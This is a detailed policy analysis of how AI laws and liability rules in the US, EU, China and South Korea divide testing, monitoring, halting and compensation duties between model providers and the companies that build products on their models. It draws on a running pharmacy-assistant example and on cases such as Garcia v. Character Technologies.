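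Provider A also has some say over when a changed model needs a new report. Large developers must publish one for a "substantially modified" version, and they explain in their own frameworks how they decide what that means. A developer could write its framework to treat customers' fine-tuning as too minor to count. Someone who removes the refusals from a published frontier model has no duties under any of the three laws, much as in the EU.

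### Laws on whoever runs the product

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The duties fall on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to people in California, regardless of who trained the model. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's internal operations, so the pharmacy assistant is probably exempt. It probably does cover the Kumma teddy bear, whose operator would be FoloToy, not OpenAI.

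An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. It may not let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a child, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, it must report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

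The operator of a wrapper may find this duty hard to meet alone. For example, an operator that used Fable 5 through the API in June had the legal duty but not the system prompt that Anthropic had improved for its own chat service. SB 243 doesn't require a model's maker to share such a fix or disclose that one exists. But the law does apply to the company that can see a conversation turning dangerous and interrupt it, and it lets an injured user sue that company.

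Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave the replacement's start date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delayed it.

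Colorado's new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about a person's access to things like jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care, according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The developer must give the deployer information including the technology's intended uses, known limits, categories of training data and instructions for use. The deployer must notify people and keep records. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the decision and the technology's part in it within 30 days. The deployer must also offer the person a way to correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

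When a decision breaks Colorado's discrimination law, the developer and deployer share responsibility in proportion to their fault (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). The developer is responsible only if the deployer used the technology as intended. Like the EU's rules on high-risk systems, this gives developers a reason to define the intended use narrowly. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix most violations before Colorado's attorney general acts.

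This law probably wouldn't cover the pharmacy assistant, because answering a pharmacist's question about ibuprofen doesn't decide anyone's access to health care. It might cover an assistant that reviewed repeat prescriptions overnight and refused some. The firm would then be the developer and the pharmacy the deployer. Provider A's position would be less clear, because it sold a general model and may never have intended anyone to use it to refuse prescriptions.

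Colorado's rules implementing the law were still in draft when the attorney general's office held its hearing on 26 October. The office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied that such a statement doesn't bind the office, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and when the first duties take effect. The rules will also implement a new Colorado chatbot law, HB 26-1263.

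California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover fewer companies. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Anthropic's policy calls for a meaningful review of medical advice without defining one, and the pharmacy firm could use California's definition in its contracts. In Colorado, a company can still have duties when a person makes the final decision, if the output had more than a trivial effect on it.

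### The shutdown bill that California rejected

California nearly enacted a much stricter law on model makers. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million.

Before training such a model, the developer would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly. That meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version of the model that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write down when it would do this, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure such as hospitals or power supplies.

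The bill based responsibility for a modified model on the size of the modification. A company that fine-tuned a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, costing more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the tuned copy would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The pharmacy firm's tuning used about 1/830,000 of the compute threshold, so Provider A would have stayed responsible for catastrophic risks from the tuned copy.

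A company that ran a large computing cluster would also have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the resources they used. A customer who only sent questions to a hosted model wouldn't have triggered this duty.

Much of the opposition to the bill came from people who publish models or build on published ones. An early draft seemed to require developers to be able to shut down copies on other people's machines, which nobody can do. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still argued that developers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might switch off. Her objection fits the early draft better, because the limited version didn't allow anyone to switch off a downloaded copy. The objection does apply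 to products built on closed models, but the providers of those models can already withdraw them.

The duty to guard against derivatives was harder to defend. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, argued that lawmakers should regulate applications instead of the underlying technology, because a model's maker can't foresee every use. If its model is closed, Provider A can inspect the tuned copy and refuse to run it. The maker of an open model can't do either, so not publishing might have been the only sure way to avoid responsibility for dangerous derivatives.

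In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. His argument is reasonable for risks such as a wrong dose, which depend heavily on the product. It is weaker for help with nerve agents, because the ability to give that help comes from the model, and a pharmacy or toymaker can't test for it.

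The shutdown duty would have changed little about what Anthropic and OpenAI can do, since Anthropic cut off Fable 5 with no such law in force. But a plan written in advance that set the conditions for a shutdown and assessed who depended on the model might have helped Fable 5's customers more than the ability to shut it down.

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts, and SB 53 drew on the group's recommendations. SB 53 kept the vetoed bill's written safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the shutdown duty, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the duties on computing clusters. It also dropped the duty to prevent downstream misuse, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that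 SB 53 imposes no downstream liability on developers.

California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026. An earlier draft of SB 53 postponed them to 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, and the final version left them out. Illinois then adopted an audit requirement that starts in 2028. New York similarly dropped a halting requirement when it amended its RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in 2025 forbade large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

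### China: filing the model, registering the product

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider is anyone who uses generative AI to offer such a service, including through an API, so both the model's maker and a company that builds a product on the model can be providers.

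In China, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before launch. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The company applies to its provincial cyberspace office, which reviews the application and passes it to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

The tests for a filing are unusually specific. Under a 2024 technical document, companies had to put at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by refusing everything. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025. The questions mainly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and other matters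 that Chinese law restricts, so a model could pass and still answer medical questions poorly, such as those about warfarin.

A product that directly calls a model someone else has already filed can use a simpler procedure, called registration, with the provincial office alone. The Cyberspace Administration reported that 238 services completed filing in 2024 and 105 products registered. A product must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. Users can then find out which company's model is supposed to be answering, which neither US law nor the providers' standard contracts guarantee.

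Registration avoids testing the same model repeatedly, but it works only if the product behaves like the model. The experiments on system instructions and tools showed that it often doesn't. Fine-tuning also changes the model that passed, so a company that retrains a filed model probably can't rely on registration alone. The same applies to a company whose router switches to an unfiled model at busy times.

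The product's maker still has duties after registration. When it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model or take other measures, and report the matter. When it discovers a user doing something illegal, it must warn them or restrict, suspend or end their service, keep records and report the user. This duty to halt is much clearer than any in the US laws. But the government that imposes it uses the same powers to censor political speech, so a country that copied the procedure would have to be careful about which content triggers it.

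The pharmacy firm might not need a filing if only pharmacists used its assistant, because the measures exclude services that companies don't offer to the public. That exclusion wouldn't cover a version for patients. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so the firm would have to rebuild the product on a filed Chinese model and repeat its medicine tests.

### South Korea: one act for developers and product makers

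South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to two kinds of AI business: developers, which make and supply AI, and companies that use a developer's AI to offer their own product or service. Provider A is a developer. The pharmacy firm is in the second group, or in both if its fine-tuning counts as development.

Both have to tell users in advance when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI. High-impact systems can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in listed areas such as health care, hiring and lending. A business that offers one must have a plan for managing its risks, be able to explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, have people supervise it and keep documents. If the record reader makes the assistant a medical device, these duties probably apply to it.

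The act adds safety duties for systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and meet the government's other criteria. AI businesses must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The article refers to AI businesses in general, so read literally, it might cover a company that builds a product on such a system. But only the company that trained the model could do most of this work.

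The pharmacies would probably count as users, who have no duties under the act, unlike deployers of high-risk systems in the EU. South Korea therefore relies on the firm to design a product that pharmacists can supervise, but does not require the pharmacies to supervise it.

The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order a business to stop or correct it. A business that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a company such as OpenAI, a fine that small matters far less than the order. Foreign companies above certain sizes must appoint a representative in South Korea.

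### What Congress could change

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a general override would need an act of Congress. Two proposals in 2026 would do this, but neither had become law by early December.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill on 4 June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*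 (2026).

That wording would threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which regulate companies because they trained a model. It would be harder to use against SB 243 or Colorado's law, which concern how companies offer or use a product. If the draft passed and courts read it this way, the federal government would supervise model makers and the states would supervise products, but no one would necessarily supervise what passes between model makers and product companies.

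The Senate's plan goes further on halting, because it would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill, which Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating, would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report based mainly on congressional aides. The bill would also override state AI laws, but its text has not been published, so it is unclear whether that includes laws on products.

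The negotiators disagreed in September over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. That would be a larger change than the override, since no US state tests models itself or appoints anyone to do so. A power to block a release would not address a fault that appears in a customer's product months later.

### Who must test, monitor and halt

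The table gives the main duties in each law. "Nobody" means the law creates no specific duty, though a regulator or court may have other powers.

| Law | Test | Monitor | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer, under its own published framework | Frontier developer reports critical incidents; it must watch customers' use only if its framework commits it to | Nobody |
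| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same, with faster reports | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same from 2028, with a yearly audit | The same, with faster reports | Nobody |
| California SB 243 | Nobody | Operator counts crisis referrals | Operator keeps the chatbot offline if it has no suicide protocol |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Nobody; developer tells deployer about known limits | Deployer keeps records and offers human review of adverse decisions | Nobody |
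| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer, before release and every year | Developer reports incidents and guards against dangerous derivatives | Developer, for copies it controls; large computing clusters, for some customers |
| China's interim measures | Provider of the filed service; lighter check for a product that calls it | Service provider acts on illegal content and use that it discovers | Service provider stops illegal content and restricts or cuts off offending users |
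| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI business assesses risks of the largest systems and manages those of high-impact ones | The same business; people must supervise high-impact systems | AI business, if the ministry orders it |

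## Who pays when a product built on another company's model causes harm?

Most of the laws described so far let a regulator fine a company or stop its product, but they don't compensate the people harmed. A patient who bleeds because an assistant missed a drug interaction usually has to sue for compensation. The contracts between the companies don't limit what the patient can claim, but the patient must prove that a particular company is responsible, which is harder the further removed that company is from the pharmacy.

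### What the patient has to prove

In the United States, these claims mostly come under state law, which varies. A patient who sues for negligence must prove that a company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury. The pharmacy firm could defend itself by showing that it tested the assistant sensibly and that the fault was too rare to find.

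Strict product liability removes that defence. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless. In many states, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, so the patient might need an expert to show, for example, that the firm could have checked every answer against its medicines database.

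A company that supplied one part of a product can be liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the company substantially participated in building the part into the product and this made the product defective. A company that sells sound brakes for small cars isn't liable just because a customer fits them to a lorry.

| Defendant | Negligence claim | Strict liability claim | Main difficulty |
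|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Pharmacist fell below professional standards | Usually none, because it provides a service | Pharmacist may have had good reason to trust the assistant |
| Pharmacy firm | Firm tested, warned or monitored too little | Assistant was defective | Whether the software is a product; whether the pharmacist should have caught the mistake |
| Host, reseller or router | It should have known of the danger and could have acted | It distributed a defective product | It may count as a service, and may never have read the answer |
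| Provider A | It released or tuned the model without reasonable care | Model was a defective component, or Provider A helped build it into the assistant | Tracing the mistake to the model, and not to the firm's data, instructions or tools |

The patient has to find out which model answered before deciding whom to sue. If the question came in at a busy hour, Provider B's model answered it, but the firm's or the router's records may be the only evidence of this.

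A router might also rely on section 230, a 1996 US law that protects internet companies from liability for other people's speech (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The router would argue that the answer came from Provider B. Provider B would find the same defence harder to use because its own model wrote the answer.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

One lawsuit tested whether a claim over an app could also be brought against a technology company behind it. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became dependent on it and withdrew from ordinary life. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

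*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Garcia's allegations about Google. Character Technologies' founders had worked at Google on a chat model called LaMDA, which Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was first built at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to it. From 2023, Google's cloud business also supplied the chips that ran it. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the company's model and rehired the founders.

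On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of the claims go ahead. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would make a valid claim.

Conway accepted two grounds on which Google could be held liable. The first was as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips. If so, Google had arguably taken a substantial part in building its models into the app. It would not have been enough for Character Technologies to use technology similar to what Google had made public.

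Garcia's second argument was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its chat models and to cloud services that Google had tailored to Character Technologies' needs.

The judge also treated the app as a product for product liability claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. She found that the defendants owed a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

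Google replied that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. The defendants also argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the whole case, but Conway wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis of this point cursory and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

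The case never reached trial. A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News. Dawn reported that the settlements still needed court approval at the time, and the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that the filings did not disclose the terms.

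The court never decided whether Google had supplied any part of the app, whether that part was defective or whether it contributed to Sewell's death. It also did not decide whether the output was protected speech or how Google and Character Technologies should share any damages. Other courts may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Would the same claims reach an ordinary model provider?

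Google's relationship with Character Technologies was unusual. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how the technology began inside Google, left with the founders and partly came back through the licence and the hiring. Provider A, by contrast, has only sold the pharmacy firm an API and a tuning service.

The claim against Provider A is easier in one respect, because its model is plainly part of the assistant. But the patient still has to show that the model was defective. Provider A would reply that every general-purpose model makes some mistakes about medicines, and that the firm knew this when it chose one. Comparing the tuned model with the original would help. If only the tuned copy misses the interaction, the firm's training data is the likelier cause. The contracts don't require anyone to make this comparison, so the patient's expert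 may have to do it years later, when Provider A may have retired both versions.

It would also be difficult to show that Provider A helped build the model into the assistant. Conway contrasted Google's alleged role with an earlier case in which designing car seats together with a carmaker wasn't enough to make a company liable. A provider that sells the same service to everybody probably does even less. A provider does more if it sends engineers to help write the assistant's instructions, or tests the tuned copy for use in pharmacies. The rule may therefore discourage providers from giving help that would make their customers' products safer.

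Aiding-and-abetting liability creates a similar problem for monitoring. Conway noted that ignoring warning signs doesn't amount to actual knowledge, so a provider that never reads its flagged messages is safer from this claim than one that reads them and does nothing. Negligence law, however, gives providers a reason to read them, since the patient can argue that a reasonable provider would have. How strong that reason is depends on whether courts decide that a provider owes a duty to its customers' customers.

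### Newer cases

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about safety. The case concerns OpenAI's own conduct, not a customer's product. It could still help people injured by customers' products, because a judgment on what monitoring a model provider should do would be useful evidence in a negligence claim.

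In June 2026, as Schneier recounts, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer. Both rulings put responsibility on the company that presents the answer to the public. The pharmacy firm could expect the same treatment, and an on-screen warning that AI makes mistakes might not protect it. Neither ruling shows whether such a company could make a separate model provider share the cost.

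In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a claim against Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling extends possible responsibility from the employers that used the product to the company that made it, whose role resembles the pharmacy firm's.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

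The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give injured people a clearer claim against model providers. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

Under the new directive, software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The pharmacy firm is therefore a manufacturer, and must compensate a patient in Ireland if a defect in the assistant injured them, even if the firm was careful. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product and, as Blycha and colleagues note, its ability to keep learning after sale.

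The firm might argue that a wrong answer about warfarin is information, not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed a column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes. Courts have yet to decide whether the argument works for an assistant, but it will probably be weaker there because the wrong answer results from a fault in how the software works.

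A component can be anything that a manufacturer builds into a product or connects to it, including a digital service that the product can't work without. Provider A's hosted model seems to fit that description. If the model was defective and made the assistant defective, Provider A and the firm are both liable. Provider A has a defence if the defect came from the firm's design of the assistant or its instructions to Provider A. Provider A would surely use this defence if the record reader had opened the wrong patient's file.

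Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for a defect that probably didn't exist when they sold the product. They can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates they still control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. Provider A could therefore be liable if it weakened a safeguard months after the firm finished testing.

#### When somebody changes the product

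Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes its manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee, and makes the product more dangerous. Because this test is based on risk rather than computation, the rule could cover a fine-tuner that uses far less computation than the AI Act's threshold.

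Tuning the model probably wouldn't transfer Provider A's liability to the pharmacy firm. The directive treats a change that the manufacturer authorises as within its control, and Provider A sells the tuning service. The patient could then seek compensation from both companies. If a firm instead downloads a model and removes its refusals, the maker has no control over that copy. The firm would then be liable as a manufacturer, except for defects in parts that its changes didn't affect.

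The directive doesn't cover free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unclear whether this exemption would apply to a model that a large company releases for free, since the company may publish the weights to win customers for its other services. Either way, a company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for that product.

#### Evidence, intermediaries and recourse

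The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient has presented a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. These rules would let a patient ask for Provider A's test results, which the firm may never have seen, but they help less if the company kept no logs.

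Intermediaries mostly become liable when the patient can't readily sue the manufacturer. If Provider A has no base in the EU, the patient can sue the model's importer or Provider A's authorised representative in the EU. A cloud host's European branch might count as the importer. A reseller or router looks more like a distributor. A distributor becomes liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and it doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.

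If several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them. No contract can exclude or limit this liability to the patient. The company that pays can then claim a contribution from the others under national law, and the indemnities and caps in their contracts can affect that claim. Under a special rule, a small company that makes software components can agree with a customer in advance that the customer won't claim against it.

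The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover the pharmacy's lost sales. It also doesn't make the pharmacy a manufacturer, so a claim that the pharmacist should have caught the mistake still depends on Irish negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier to prove when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

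### When the company facing users can't pay

Character Technologies, which filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, is a useful test case. It was not a wrapper when Sewell used the app, because it trained its own model. It later cut costs by further training existing open-weight models instead of developing its own, according to a declaration by its chief executive. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the declaration from the news site 404 Media. That change made the company a fine-tuner, but the quoted passage doesn't name the models or their makers. An injured user who wanted to sue the maker of an underlying model would first have to identify it.

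Lawsuits were only part of Character.ai's trouble. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, and in August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's own filings describe the business as unsustainable even without the legal costs. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that liability destroys AI companies, but better evidence that a company with a popular product can have very little money to pay the people it harms.

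Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts Character.AI's debts at more than $50 million. On 2 December the company named the winning bidders for its assets in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million for the app, and Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If Disney pays entirely in cash, the two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts even before legal fees.

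The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). After such a sale, the app can continue under a new owner that generally isn't liable for earlier injuries. The injured people claim against the sale money instead. They are normally paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and may receive only a fraction of what a court would have awarded.

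Google's 2024 deal shows another way that a company's assets can be separated from its liabilities. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) describes how Google hired the founders and licensed the technology instead of buying the company. A buyer of the whole company would usually have taken on its debts and lawsuits too. Garcia alleged that the deal left the company a shell.

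Being able to sue an upstream company matters most to an injured person when the company they dealt with is insolvent. The amount they can recover from it depends on whether the law makes each defendant liable for the full damages or only for its share. Suppose a court sets damages at $900,000 and finds the bankrupt pharmacy firm 60% at fault and Provider A 40%. In a state like Florida, which has mostly abolished liability for the full amount, Provider A pays $360,000 and the patient may lose the rest. Under the EU directive, Provider A would owe the patient the full $900,000 and would bear the loss if the firm couldn't contribute. The directive also allows EU countries to set up compensation funds for people whose injuries no solvent company will pay for.

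### What American lawmakers have proposed

Two bills before the US Senate would divide liability in nearly opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people could sue a developer over an unsafe design or a missing warning. A deployer would take on the developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

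The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when a licensed professional used their product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails. Under the bill, a patient who bled after a pharmacist relied on the assistant would probably have a claim only against the pharmacist or the pharmacy. This makes sense if the pharmacist had the time and knowledge to check the answer, but it would be unfair if only the developer could have found the fault. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

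More recently, several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by AI agents.

Since January 2026, California has barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that another company in the supply chain was at fault.

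### The argument over strict liability

Some people want to go further and make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they were. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule that a person who keeps a tiger must pay if it hurts somebody, whatever precautions they took. The attraction is that an injured person wouldn't need to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records they can't see. The company would also have a reason to look for dangers that no regulator had thought of.

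The law professor John McGinnis objects that courts can't know enough to weigh all the consequences. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes his argument that injuries are visible while many of AI's benefits are not, so strict liability could discourage systems that do far more good than harm. The objection has some force for the pharmacy assistant, which might prevent ten bleeds for every one it causes and get no credit in court. But the same is true of medicines and cars, which companies still sell under product liability rules, although, unlike the tiger rule, those rules usually require a defect.

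Kahn raises two further objections about the supply chain. One is that strict liability could lead to fewer open models. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the copies and may earn nothing from their users. If it had to pay for every injury caused by any copy, it would probably stop publishing. An exemption for open models would avoid this, but people in the position of Character.AI's users would then have nobody to sue once the app's maker had gone out of business. A narrower rule could hold the publisher liable only for dangers it could have found before release.

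The other is that model providers might move into their customers' markets. Suppose the pharmacy firm pays Provider A $36,000 a year, and the firm's assistant causes one $900,000 injury every 25 years, which also averages $36,000 a year. If Provider A had to pay for every injury, it would need to double its price to cover the cost. It might instead refuse medical customers and sell its own pharmacy assistant, since it would then control the instructions and the tools and keep the whole price. That could be safer, because the company that knew the model best would also design the product, but pharmacies would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

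Schneier would hold an organisation liable for the AI agents it deploys, as if they were its employees. Otherwise, he argues, a company could avoid responsibility for bad advice by replacing its doctors or lawyers with software. This rule would give the injured person an obvious defendant and the deployer a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. But a pharmacy can't inspect Provider A's model, and has little chance of negotiating a contract that makes Provider A share the cost.

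### Can insurance fill the gap?

Insurance could pay the patient even if the pharmacy firm had failed, provided the policy covered AI mistakes. Ordinary business policies may not cover them. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The firm would have to check its own policy and the pharmacies'.

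Insurers have good reason to be wary of covering these products. They can predict the cost of car accidents because most happen independently, but a fault in one popular model could injure the customers of thousands of companies in the same week. Insurers also need to know how often a product fails, and past claims are a poor guide to that when the provider changes its model several times a year.

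Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could hold back the use of AI agents unless companies have a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Insurance could also improve safety if insurers asked for evidence before covering a product. For example, an insurer might require the pharmacy firm to compare its tuned model with the original, keep its logs for ten years and have someone on duty at night. The standard contracts assign these jobs to nobody, but the insurer would have a financial stake in whether the firm did them.

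## Which proposed division of duties works best?

The contracts, laws and liability rules described so far leave several useful jobs undone, such as comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. To decide who should do such a job, economists start by looking for the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The idea goes back to early work by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi.

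Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that this idea assumes either party can prevent the accident completely by itself, so that a second precaution would be a waste. Most AI risks don't fit that assumption. Provider A can make its model less likely to miss a drug interaction, and the pharmacy firm can check answers against its medicines database, but neither precaution prevents every error.

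When both parties can reduce a risk, the aim is to make this total as small as possible:

x + y + p(x, y)h

Here x and y are what the two parties spend on precautions, and h is the harm an accident causes. The probability of an accident, p, falls as either party spends more. Each should keep spending as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. In Shavell's analysis the two parties are the person who causes the accident and the victim, but the same calculation applies to two companies that can each prevent harm to a patient.

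### One safeguard and 100 checks

Suppose 100 companies have each built a product on Provider A's model. Each product has a 2% chance a year of causing a $10 million loss, so expected losses are $20 million a year. Provider A could spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that halves every product's risk. Each company could also spend $30,000 a year on checking its own product, which would halve whatever risk remained.

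| Precautions | Yearly cost | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20m | $20m |
| Provider A's safeguard only | $1m | $10m | $11m |
| The companies' checks only | $3m | $10m | $13m |
| Both | $4m | $5m | $9m |

Provider A is the least-cost avoider, but giving it the whole duty would limit the benefit to $11 million. With the safeguard in place, the checks prevent another $5 million of losses for $3 million, so both precautions are worth buying.

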